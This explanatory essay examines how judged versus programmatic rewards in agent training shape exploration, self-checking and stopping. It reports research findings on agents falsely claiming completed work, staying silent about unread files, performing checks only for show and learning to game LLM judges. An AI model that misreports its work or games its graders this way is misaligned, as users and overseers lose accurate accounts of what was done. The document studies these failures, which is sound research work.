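An agent can claim success in one sentence, but exploring, retrying and checking take turns and time, and training strengthens them only if the attempts that contain more of them also earn a higher reward. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing how judged and programmatic rewards affect these habits. The comparison is a by-product of OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training data for agents, and its two runs differ in more than the reward.

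### Two runs that moved in opposite directions

Raoof and colleagues trained the same agent eight times by reinforcement learning, changing only the source of the tasks. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to work in a terminal by imitating a larger model, GLM-4.7. The team used RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. The agent made eight attempts at each task, and each attempt either passed or failed. An attempt could take any number of turns but earned zero if it ran past 30 minutes.

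The team then looked closely at two of the runs. The first used pymethods2test, a set of competitive-programming problems rewritten so that the answer is a single Python function, which unit tests check. A typical solution is about 20 lines long. The second used llm-verifier-freelancer, a more varied set of freelancers' tasks. Judging by that name and the team's label, "LLM-verifier run", a language model decides whether an attempt passes.

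To see what training changed, the team counted features of the agent's trajectories on benchmark tasks before and after training. For each run, they also showed GPT-5 30 pairs of trajectories, one from before training and one from after on the same task, and asked which was better.

| Measure | Unit-test run | LLM-verifier run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | 0.47, peak of 0.51, then 0.14 | 0.54 rising to 0.73 |
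| Attempts that timed out in training | about 80% at the end | 18% to 36% throughout |
| Turns per trajectory | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls | +31% | −8% |
| Tokens per trajectory | +29% | +1% |
| Thinking tokens | +116% | −42% |
| Self-correction phrases | +81% | −59% |
| GPT-5 preferred the trained agent | 25 of 30 pairs | 22 of 30 pairs |

Training with unit tests as the reward made the agent work longer, call more tools and correct itself more often. Training with an LLM verifier reduced all three. On one finance task, the verifier-trained agent went from 113 turns and 55 tool calls before training to 12 turns and 6 tool calls after. GPT-5 preferred the longer work in the unit-test run and the shorter work in the verifier run, so it wasn't simply favoring length.

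The unit-test run also went wrong. Its reward peaked around step 35 of 48 and then collapsed, as long stretches of reasoning replaced tool calls and most attempts ran out of time. Asynchronous training may have contributed. An update could use trajectories from a policy up to 16 updates old, so the policy could have kept getting slower for a while before the zero rewards for timeouts had any effect. The team released a checkpoint from before the collapse, which solved 33% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, up from 19% before training. Of the 100 tasks in that test, 18 went from failed to passed and one went from passed to failed.

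### Does a hard reward encourage effort?

Raoof and colleagues attribute the extra activity to how hard the unit-test reward was to improve. It stayed around one half, so the agent gained more by working a problem thoroughly than by looking for a shortcut. They regard the later collapse as a downside of the same pressure. In the other run, the reward rose easily, and the policy learned to refine an approach it already had.

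Part of this follows from the update rule. Training lengthens trajectories when, among the eight attempts at one task, the longer ones pass more often than the shorter ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the group says nothing about length. But the average rewards don't separate the two runs. For pass-or-fail rewards with average p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at p = 0.47, 0.50 at p = 0.54 and 0.44 at p = 0.73. The LLM-verifier run therefore started with as much contrast between attempts as the unit-test run and lost little of it. (An average can hide tasks that the policy always or never solves, so this is a rough comparison.)

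Two other runs in the same set also count against difficulty as a full explanation. On inferredbugs, a set of real bug fixes, the reward rose from 0.21 to 0.46, so it was similarly unsaturated for much of the run. Yet the trained policy averaged 15.6% on the three core benchmarks, compared with 15.1% before training, and that gain is smaller than the 2-point spread between repeated runs. On code-contests, the reward only reached 0.14 and the average stayed at 15.1%. Benchmark scores don't measure how often agents show these habits, so the agents may have become more persistent without solving more.

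A simpler explanation for the opposite directions is that long attempts are useful on some tasks and a sign of failure on others. Another round of debugging may fix a small function, but when an agent keeps sending malformed arguments to a tool, its longest attempts are the ones that have gone wrong. GPT-5's comments on the LLM-verifier run describe an untrained agent repeating malformed tool calls in this way. If that is typical, any reasonable reward, including a programmatic one, would have shortened the agent's trajectories. The training logs contain the length and reward of every attempt in each group of eight, so they could be used to test this.

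The published figures also suggest that much of what the unit tests taught was finishing. Raoof and colleagues report the success rate in two ways, over all attempts and over only those that ended without an error or timeout. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of attempts that reached a verdict:

before training: 0.19 / 0.652 = 29%

after training: 0.33 / 0.541 = 61%

The success rate among attempts with a verdict fell, so the whole improvement came from more attempts reaching a verdict. The team thinks the additional attempts were the harder ones, which would explain the fall. Calls that mark a task complete also rose, from about 0.6 per trajectory (1.9% of 31.3 calls) to 1.2 (3.0% of 40.9). Raoof and colleagues cite the higher share as evidence that the policy hadn't learned to stop early. A reward that gives nothing to unfinished attempts would also be expected to raise that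 share. If the untrained agent's attempts often broke off partway, the same incentive to finish could account for some of the increase in turns.

The large percentage increases in thinking and self-correction start from small numbers. Thinking tokens rose from 30 to 65 per trajectory, but the agent's total output also rose, from 4,254 tokens to 6,499, so thinking remained about 1% or less of the total. Self-correction phrases rose from 0.63 to 1.14 per trajectory, or from 0.15 to 0.18 per thousand tokens. The number of tool calls per turn didn't change. The trained agent mostly kept going for longer at about the same pace.

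It is unclear whether the trained agent also explored more widely, because these counts measure how much it did, not how many different files or approaches it tried. In 8 of the 30 pairs, GPT-5 noted that the trained agent made fewer calls or wrote a shorter trajectory. The paper's main text describes the trained policy as replacing loops of thinking and searching with "a compact explore, patch, and submit policy", which is hard to reconcile with the appendix.

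The comparison between the two runs is weaker still, because the team seems to have measured them on different tasks. Both runs started from the same policy, but that policy produced 0.63 self-correction phrases per trajectory in the unit-test run's measurements and 19.7 in the LLM-verifier run's. The unit-test figures come from SWE-bench Verified. The LLM-verifier figures probably come from FinanceAgent, a benchmark of questions about company filings, since the team reports that run's before-and-after scores there. Self-correction in the LLM-verifier run fell by 59% from this much higher starting level, but it was still 8.0 phrases per trajectory, seven times the figure for the unit-test run.

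The two runs may also have differed in length, since the analysis covers about 11,000 training trajectories from one and 53,000 from the other. Each set of habits comes from a single run. Raoof and colleagues repeated the unit-test run with small variations, but they used the repeats to compare benchmark scores rather than habits. The runs therefore differed in reward type, kind of task, difficulty, evaluation and possibly amount of training, and any of these could have produced the difference in habits.

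### Checks that change the result and checks that only show

Even a clean comparison would need to separate useful checks from displayed ones, because a count of self-correction phrases includes both. A useful check can change the result, for example when the agent runs the tests, sees a failure and fixes the bug. A displayed check appears in the trajectory or the final report but makes no difference to the result, for example when the agent writes "let me double-check this" and then checks nothing.

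Suppose an agent would succeed with probability p if it stopped now, and a check would raise that to p + Δ. Under an accurate checker, the expected reward rises by Δ. A judge accepts right results with some probability t and wrong ones at its false-positive rate f. Its expected reward is pt + (1 − p)f, so the same check raises it by only Δ(t − f). A judge that reads the trajectory may also accept an attempt more readily because it contains a visible check. Call that extra acceptance d. Then

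gain from a check under an accurate checker = Δ

gain from a check under a judge = Δ(t − f) + d

Sun and colleagues' screenshot judge accepted 27.9% of wrong results on desktop tasks (f). If it also accepted 80% of right results (t, an invented figure), t − f would be about 0.52, and a check that raised the chance of success by 10 points would raise the judged reward by about 5 points. The judge would therefore give roughly half as much incentive for useful checking as a reward that made no errors. If d is positive, it also rewards displayed checking that does not change the chance of success (Δ = 0). The web-agent judges had this weakness, since they accepted more failed runs after researchers rewrote only the reasoning.

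A judge that reads only the result has d = 0. An agent trained under it has no reason to make a show of checking, and less reason to check its work than an agent trained under unit tests. The drop in self-correction under the LLM verifier would fit this if the verifier read only the finished work, but the difference in tasks could explain it just as well. A checker doesn't reward every useful check either. If the tests cover only part of what the user wanted, checking the rest takes time and has a Δ of zero for the reward.

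*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve current models on reviewing sets of files, such as a code repository or a collection of mathematical proofs, that contained planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of it was missing. On these tasks, no other check can replace reading the files.

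Smyth and colleagues saw the displayed kind of checking when they gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. It also stated that every step was justified and that it had checked the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version in front of it, but they call this an interpretation. A grader that reads only the report would see what looks like a careful review. A grader that also had the file could catch the error, but only by doing the check itself.

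These are finished commercial and open-weight models, so we can't tell from the example which reward, if any, taught the habit. Smyth and colleagues separate two choices a developer makes about a reward: how much evidence the grader can inspect and how finely it assigns credit. A judge can read every step and still return one score for the whole attempt. Training then reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any checks that verified nothing.

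Counting phrases or test commands cannot distinguish useful checks from checks made for show. A more direct method would be to save the environment's state just before each check, run the checker on the saved copy, and run it again on the final state. If the result changes from fail to pass, the agent's check was probably useful. If the agent checks more often but these changes don't become more frequent, it is learning to check for show. This method requires extra checker runs but no judge.

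### The same tasks under different rewards

Two studies of coding agents hold the tasks fixed and change the reward. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to fix bugs in code repositories, once with rewards from test results alone and once with the policy's own judgments of its attempts added. The policy compares pairs of attempts at the same task that had the same test result, and says which is better and by how much. A statistical model for paired comparisons turns these judgments into a ranking, which raises or lowers a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15. In the main setup, passing attempts get no adjustment, so the judgments only distinguish between failed attempts, which all earn zero under tests alone.

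Wu and colleagues designed the judging to reward behavior over presentation. They remove the agent's thinking before the judge sees a trajectory, so writing "let me verify" there can't raise the reward. They keep the exact commands, shorten long outputs and add simple counts, such as how many commands the agent ran before and after its last edit. For failed attempts, they ask the judge whether the agent searched the right part of the code, gathered useful evidence and made plausible edits. The judge also sees the reference fix, which the agent never sees while working.

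The policy with the additional judgments solved more tasks in all three configurations on SWE-bench Verified. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 33.2% with the shorter training budget and from 32.1% to 34.7% with the longer one, and a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random bonuses within the same range didn't reproduce the gains. The changes in habits were small:

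| Habit on SWE-bench Verified | Tests only | Tests plus judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a related file before the first edit | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Search-to-edit conversion | 46.5% | 49.4% |
| Post-edit test rate | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Duplicate commands | 20.9% | 20.8% |
| Errors per attempt | 13.38 | 12.76 |
| Searches per attempt | 4.74 | 4.06 |

The agent searched about 14% less and turned more of its searches into edits. The change was in the same direction as in the LLM-verifier run but much weaker, and here the tasks were the same. Testing after an edit hardly changed, which is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues' instructions mention verifying the result only for successful attempts, and the main setup doesn't use judgments of those. This experiment offers some evidence that judging can make exploration more efficient, but very little on whether it makes agents check their work.

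*SWE-RM* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, testing four versions of the reward on the same kind of coding task. The judge is a 30-billion-parameter model trained to predict from the trajectory and the final code change whether an attempt solved the issue. One policy learned from tests alone, one from the judge alone and one from both. A fourth learned from a poorly calibrated judge, which was about as good as the first judge at picking the best of several attempts, but whose scores matched the actual chance of success less closely. The table gives the percentage of tasks each policy solved on four other benchmarks after training.

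| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with a good judge worked about as well as training with tests, while a bad judge cut the success rate by a third to a half. With the judge alone, the policy improved faster at first and then leveled off below the others on SWE-bench Verified. This is consistent with the policy learning from finer distinctions early on and from the judge's mistakes later. Success rates don't show whether the test-trained and judge-trained policies reached similar scores in similar ways. Running the four policies on the same tasks and counting their checks and retries would help answer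 this section's question without new training.

An experiment designed for the purpose needs tasks that both a program and a judge can score. The desktop benchmark by Wei and colleagues would do, since its checkers and their judge used the same checklist. A developer could train four copies of one policy with the following rewards:

- the checker
- a judge that sees only the final state and the answer
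- a judge that reads the whole trajectory
- the checker, with verdicts flipped at random as often as the trajectory judge gets them wrong

The last copy separates the effect of a judge's mistakes from the effect of its preferences. Since Raoof and colleagues' explanation depends on difficulty, each copy should train once on tasks the policy rarely solves and once on tasks it solves about half the time. The time limit and number of updates would stay the same, and the accurate checker would score every copy on the same held-out tasks.

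If difficulty drives effort, all four copies should work longer on one set of tasks than on the other, by similar amounts. If the type of reward matters, the copies should differ at the same difficulty, and the trajectory judge should produce more checks that change nothing. Each combination also needs repeating, because a single run can collapse for unrelated reasons. Running each combination of four rewards and two difficulties three times makes 24 runs. Raoof and colleagues' main run took 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours, so the experiment would take about 26,500 GPU-hours at that scale.

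### Stopping too early

An agent can also fail to check its work because it stops before using its full budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls, averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. It sent a fixed set of queries and stopped once it had a plausible answer. Making agents aware of their remaining budget improved their results without retraining, so they could already do more than they did by default.

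Smyth and colleagues' file reviews show something similar. Each set of files fit within the context window of every proprietary model they tested, but across all twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers told agents either to hand parts of the review to subagents (agents that the main agent starts) or to do all the work alone. With subagents, the share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Subagents add working capacity, so the instruction did more than encourage persistence, but the files and the basic task were the same.

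Training with a short limit on each attempt could teach an agent to stop early. An attempt still running at the limit earns nothing, so the agent learns to deliver something before then, and it may keep that habit when a user allows more time. Smyth and colleagues cite Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) for controlled evidence that training with a short horizon leads agents to end prematurely even when they could continue. Both judged and programmatic rewards can produce this effect, since the limit applies whatever the grader is. A judge could make it worse by accepting plausible unfinished work, because the agent then gains less by continuing.

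Sometimes the reward includes a direct charge for turns. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write small software tools and to answer questions with them in up to five turns. A correct answer was worth 2 points, multiplied by a factor that falls with the number of turns. By their formula, a correct answer earns:

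| Turns used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that has used two turns and is 60% sure of its answer expects a reward of 0.6 × 1.52 = 0.91 if it answers now. If it spends a third turn on a check that makes it certain, it gets 0.90, so even a perfect check isn't worth making. The scoring is mostly programmatic, with a language model as a fallback for comparing answers, so a programmatic reward can effectively teach an agent not to check. Tam and colleagues wanted to discourage agents from using up all their turns, and giving up checks to save turns may be sensible on short questions with a good tool.

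*SWE-RM*'s combined reward subtracts 0.5 when the agent leaves an attempt unfinished. If the judge gives the same score either way, an agent near its limit gains half a point by submitting a wrong fix instead of none. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to finish, but also to submit work it hasn't checked.

The habits an agent learns before reinforcement learning also matter. Raoof and colleagues trained models by imitation on two sets of example trajectories with the same total number of tokens. One set contained only trajectories of at least five turns, and the other was chosen at random. The model trained on the longer trajectories solved 24.7% of the SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.3% for the other model, and scored 3.5 points higher on average across three benchmarks. A policy that has learned from short, hasty examples has less persistence for either reward to strengthen.

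### Combining tests with a judge

Adding a judge's score to the test result could combine the tests' reliable verdicts with the judge's finer distinctions, and results from *SWE-RM* and Wu and colleagues suggest that this can help. The difficulty is deciding how much reward the judge may give a failed attempt. In *SWE-RM*, the judge's score runs from 0 to 1 and a passing attempt earns an extra 1, so a failure scored at 0.95 earns nearly as much as a success scored at 0.05, which earns 1.05. Wu and colleagues cap the reward for a failure at 0.15 and give a success 1.

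A small bound offers little protection when every attempt in a group fails, because dividing by the standard deviation can give the best-ranked failure as large an advantage as a success would get.

Tam and colleagues describe a run in which a combined reward went wrong within seven steps. In the tool-writing half of their task, the model writes a Python function and a schema that tells another model how to call it. A program first checks that the function name and parameters in the two agree, and ends the attempt if they don't. A copy of the model then tries the tool on test questions, and a 30-billion-parameter judge scores the quality of the code. Over the first five steps, the share of attempts that failed the first check fell from 34.9% to 2.6%, and the judge's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.72. The failure rate then jumped to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. The model had started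 splitting its code into several functions with plausible names, while the schema referred to one that didn't exist.

Tam and colleagues blame the mismatch between the two graders. When the schema named a missing function, the program gave zero but the judge's scoring rule only halved the score. They calculate that a broken tool could then earn 0.2, and would become more likely if the judge's score exceeded twice the group's average reward. The judge's score can't exceed 1, so the average would have to be below 0.5. In step 5 the average reward was above 2 even without the judge's share, so partial credit could have reinforced broken tools only in groups where almost everything failed. Tam and colleagues also write that the program ended such attempts before the judge scored them, in which case they would have earned no partial credit.

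Their other explanation is more convincing. In steps 3 to 5, tools built from several helper functions passed more test questions, and the judge's instructions favored well-decomposed code. On this account, the policy learned the style because it accompanied good work, then took it so far that it broke the naming rule. The cause remains uncertain because this happened in one run and the team changed several things afterwards. The pattern resembles the results with planted preferences, where features that were more common in good answers emerged first.

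Tam and colleagues' practical advice holds under either explanation. They recommend putting every rule the program enforces into the judge's instructions, with an example of a violation. They also recommend tracking each type of failure separately, because the average reward looked healthy until the jump. They advise using the judge's score only for attempts that pass the program's checks, or only to break ties between them.

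That last recommendation, to judge only successes, conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results. Of the versions they tested, the one that applied the judge only to failures had the highest average accuracy and solved the most tasks at least once in three tries. The two teams are protecting against different problems. A tool with a missing function is useless and should get no credit, whereas an agent whose bug fix fails its tests may still have found the right file. Judging only successes also gives up the extra learning signal in groups where every attempt fails, which are common on hard tasks.

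But those are also the groups in which Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's mistakes spread. Wu and colleagues gave their judge the reference fix, did not show it the thinking text and asked it only to rank attempts. A developer whose judge reads the agent's full account of a failed attempt, without a reference, would be using the judge where the policy can gain the most reward by sounding as if it had made progress.

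## Why do agents say a task is done when it is not?

The easiest way for an agent to sound successful is to write that it succeeded. Several teams have measured how often current agents claim success when the work is not done. Their figures differ widely, partly because some teams compare the agent's report with the record of its actions and others compare it with the final state of the environment.

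### How often agents claim work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues designed their file reviews to measure this. The five scenarios include vetting a set of mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship, and in each one the agent is asked to report how it scoped its review. A script uses the tool calls to work out which files the agent read. The test is lenient: a file counts as read if the agent saw even one line that appears nowhere else in the collection. Claude Opus 4.8 then compares the final report with the list of files, without seeing the rest of the trajectory, and sorts the incomplete reviews into three groups. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models and for all twelve together.

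| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

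About four in five incomplete reviews would mislead a user, and the rate was above half for every model. Counting only explicit false claims would have made Grok 4.6 look like the most honest model, because it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

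Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users. These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior.

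Customer-service agents falsely claimed success in about 6% of the conversations that Advani (2026) examined in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The 9,876 conversations came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and covered eight families of recent models. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the closing messages of these failures by word patterns, which matched a human reader's verdict in 91.5% of 200 cases. About 36% claimed something that had not happened, such as a processed refund. Another 44% admitted that the agent could not finish or handed the customer over, and the rest were unclear. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model.

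The share also varied by domain, at 45% of failures for airline tasks, 47% for retail and 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state of the service. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but only one domain had it, so something else about the telecom tasks could explain the difference.

Browser agents often declare a task finished when they have failed it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once after a change that a competent user could work around, such as a decoy record or a save that silently fails. They scored each run on the website's stored data. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared 99% to 100% of the altered runs finished, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus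 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those had failed, so their declarations were not much more reliable.

These figures are an upper bound on false claims, because an agent can take the completion action and still report that it could not do the task. Some of the changes also forge a success response from the server, so an agent may sincerely believe it finished. These changes produced only about 350 of the roughly 2,090 failures by the six agents, or about a sixth.

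All three studies use tasks that researchers set, but Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. For each session in a random sample, they compared the claims in one report with the agent's records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

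A separate set of 339 claims was used to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. A claim can belong to more than one kind.

| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | |
| – work incomplete | 110 | "Done", after pushing the changes to the wrong repository |
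| – fails under a promised condition | 71 | A raised search limit, which the search page still overrode with the old one |
| – intermediate result taken as proof | 56 | A plugin that should "start normally", after a test with a mock client |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", from a line showing only that a code check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component without isolating it as the cause |
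| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on" a pull request that had merged an hour earlier |

Most of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had first merged the changes and passed 225 tests, and its report would have been accurate if it had stopped there. The 69.3% is a share of the errors that users noticed, so it does not show how errors are distributed in the random sample. Users have more reason to challenge a false claim of success than an agent that understates what it did.

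Developers now track the behavior too. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores the Claude 5 generation on "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding traffic.

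### Three explanations and what each predicts

Agents may learn to claim success falsely because judges reward the claim. A judge can be swayed by an account that does not match what the agent did, and Advani found that judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. If this is the cause, the share of failed attempts that end in a success claim should rise during training, especially on tasks that the agent usually fails and the judge cannot easily check.

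A small calculation shows when training strengthens the claim. Take ten failed attempts by a policy that claims success after 80% of its failures, so that eight attempts claim success and two admit failure. Let x be a number inside the model that sets the probability p of a claim, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each claim pushes x up by its advantage times 1 − p, which is 0.2, and each admission pushes x down by its advantage times p, which is 0.8. The total push on x is

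8 × 0.2 × A(claim) − 2 × 0.8 × A(admission) = 1.6 × [A(claim) − A(admission)]

If a judge accepts failed attempts more often when the agent claims success, those claims get a higher advantage in training and become more common. A judge that detects false claims and scores them lower has the opposite effect.

A checker that ignores the agent's report gives a failed attempt the same negative advantage whether the agent admits the failure or falsely claims success. Training therefore favors neither report, even though admissions appear only in failed attempts. If an agent trained on a state checker makes false claims, it probably made them at about the same rate before training, since the checker neither creates the habit nor removes it.

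Agents may learn to make false claims of completion earlier in training, when they imitate example trajectories or learn from people's ratings of their answers. Smyth and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that assertive wording makes answers look more factual to human raters without making them more factual. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing without improving their correctness as much. If so, false claims should already be common before any reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

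Smyth and colleagues offer another possible source of false claims of completion, in which no grader makes a mistake. Suppose the reviews used in training are so short that the agent always reads every file. One agent might learn to report what it did, while another learns to end every review by claiming to have read everything. Both behave identically in training, so the training signal cannot distinguish them. They differ only in deployment, when reading every file takes much more work but claiming to have done so does not. Smyth and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training tasks but differs from the intended one. They contrast it with specification gaming, in which the agent exploits an evaluator that cannot tell real completion from apparent completion.

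The argument applies better to imitation than to GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, which makes no update when every attempt at an easy task succeeds. Imitation can learn from successful attempts alone. If a developer trains only on successful trajectories, nearly all of them will end with a true completion claim, and almost none will show an agent admitting that it fell short.

These explanations can all be true of the same model. It could learn by imitation to claim completion, keep the habit through training on unit tests, and show it more often after training with a judge. To separate the causes, a developer would have to measure the share of failed attempts in which the agent claims success, both before reinforcement learning and after training with each kind of reward. Measuring false claims as a share of all attempts would be misleading, because an agent that fails less often has fewer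 chances to make one.

### Seeking apparent success

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency of models to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He thinks most of it comes from a collection of habits that earned reward in training, rather than from one coherent goal or a plan to deceive. He suspects the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and he calls the idea speculative.

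Greenblatt's evidence is his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult projects that ran without supervision. He once asked Opus 4.5 to make the functions in a code repository asynchronous so that he could interrupt them. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It also did not add any way to interrupt them and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

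Several features of these cases are ones that a judge reading reports would reward. The reports often contained long lists of finished items, sometimes with checkmarks. The agents tended to skip the harder parts, especially those where a reader could not easily tell whether the work was complete. Greenblatt found that one agent's write-up sometimes persuaded a second agent he had assigned to review the work. He reports fewer problems on ordinary software tasks with close supervision, and says his way of working makes them more common and more visible. He also says that Anthropic's system cards for the two models had led him to expect better behavior.

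*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some supporting evidence. The researchers tested nine commercial models on professional tasks and found more misrepresentation in medical, legal and financial scenarios than in software tasks with executable checks. The pattern was not uniform, though. When the researchers added pressures such as a deadline or a reward, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 misrepresented their work in about two thirds of the coding tasks, compared with just over a third of the tasks that asked them to report on tool results.

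Difficulty does not have a consistent effect either. Greenblatt saw the most problems on hard tasks, whereas Advani found higher false-success rates on easier ones, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. Both could be right if agents fail in different ways on easy and hard tasks. Failures on easy tasks may be mostly those the agent did not notice, while on a hard task it is more likely to meet an obstacle that it could report.

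In some settings, agents often understate their progress, though a general drive to look successful should make most of their reporting errors overstate it. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents on τ²-bench to end each message with a tag for the stage the task had reached. Among the models that tagged least accurately midway through a task, only 10% to 18% of the wrong midway tags claimed completion too early, and the rest named a stage that had already passed. The newest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were mostly accurate midway but identified a finished task as finished only 48% to 64% of the time. The researchers first had to remove formatting that hid GPT-6 Astra's tags. Some of the missed completions came from tasks that end with a transfer to a human, where an agent may reasonably doubt that the problem is solved.

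Simulated robots show a similar failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that controlled a body in a simulated house and had to end each task with a report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the required state in about 40% of tasks. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before reporting.

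In these settings, the agent's report is a tag or a status code that a program reads. The overclaims that Greenblatt and Smyth and colleagues describe appear in prose written for a person. If agents learned to overclaim from graders who read prose, the habit might not carry over to a tag, but the difference in tasks could also explain the contrast.

### Evidence from training with a known reward

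None of the studies of finished models can show which reward taught the habit, because developers have not disclosed the mix of judges, checkers, human ratings and example data used to train these models. A high rate of false claims therefore fits any of the three explanations. The cause is easier to examine in training runs where the reward is known, but there are few of those, and most differ from the case of an agent reporting on its own work.

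Yang and colleagues describe two such runs from earlier work. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model learned to simulate an environment by predicting what a tool would return, and a judge scored the predictions. The model began adding assurances of success, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. In SALMON, a chat assistant trained against a reward guided by written principles started ending its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until the developers added a principle against it. Both cases show that a judged reward can teach a model to assert success, as did the planted preference for self-praise in CHERRL. But neither the simulator nor the chat assistant was an agent describing its own actions.

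The closest evidence about an agent comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows what rewards it used, and outside researchers do not, but it gave this explanation after the fact. Measuring how much the graders contributed would require a comparison with an otherwise identical training run without them.

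A good judge rarely accepts a claim with no work behind it. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which Zheng and colleagues answered every prompt of a chat benchmark with the same persuasive text, which contained nothing about the task. It won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4. An agent's false claim usually comes with partial work and a plausible account of it, which makes the claim harder to reject. The cases from SWE-chat also combine real edits and passing tests with an overstated conclusion.

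For checkers, the most useful evidence is the unit-test run by Raoof and colleagues, in which far more attempts reached a verdict after training. Subtracting the attempts that passed from those that reached a verdict leaves the share of all attempts that ended normally with a wrong answer:

before training: 29% − 19% = 10%

after training: 61% − 33% = 28%

More attempts succeeded after training. Before training, most failures were errors or timeouts that a user would notice, but afterward many more were finished attempts with wrong code. A checker can encourage this shift because stopping affects the result, while what the agent writes after stopping does not.

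Raoof and colleagues did not count what the agent said in its closing messages, so the false-claim rate may not have changed. But if the agent already tended to claim success whenever it submitted, a checker that taught it to submit more often could produce many more false claims without rewarding any of them. A rising number of false claims under a programmatic reward would therefore not by itself show that the reward credits them.

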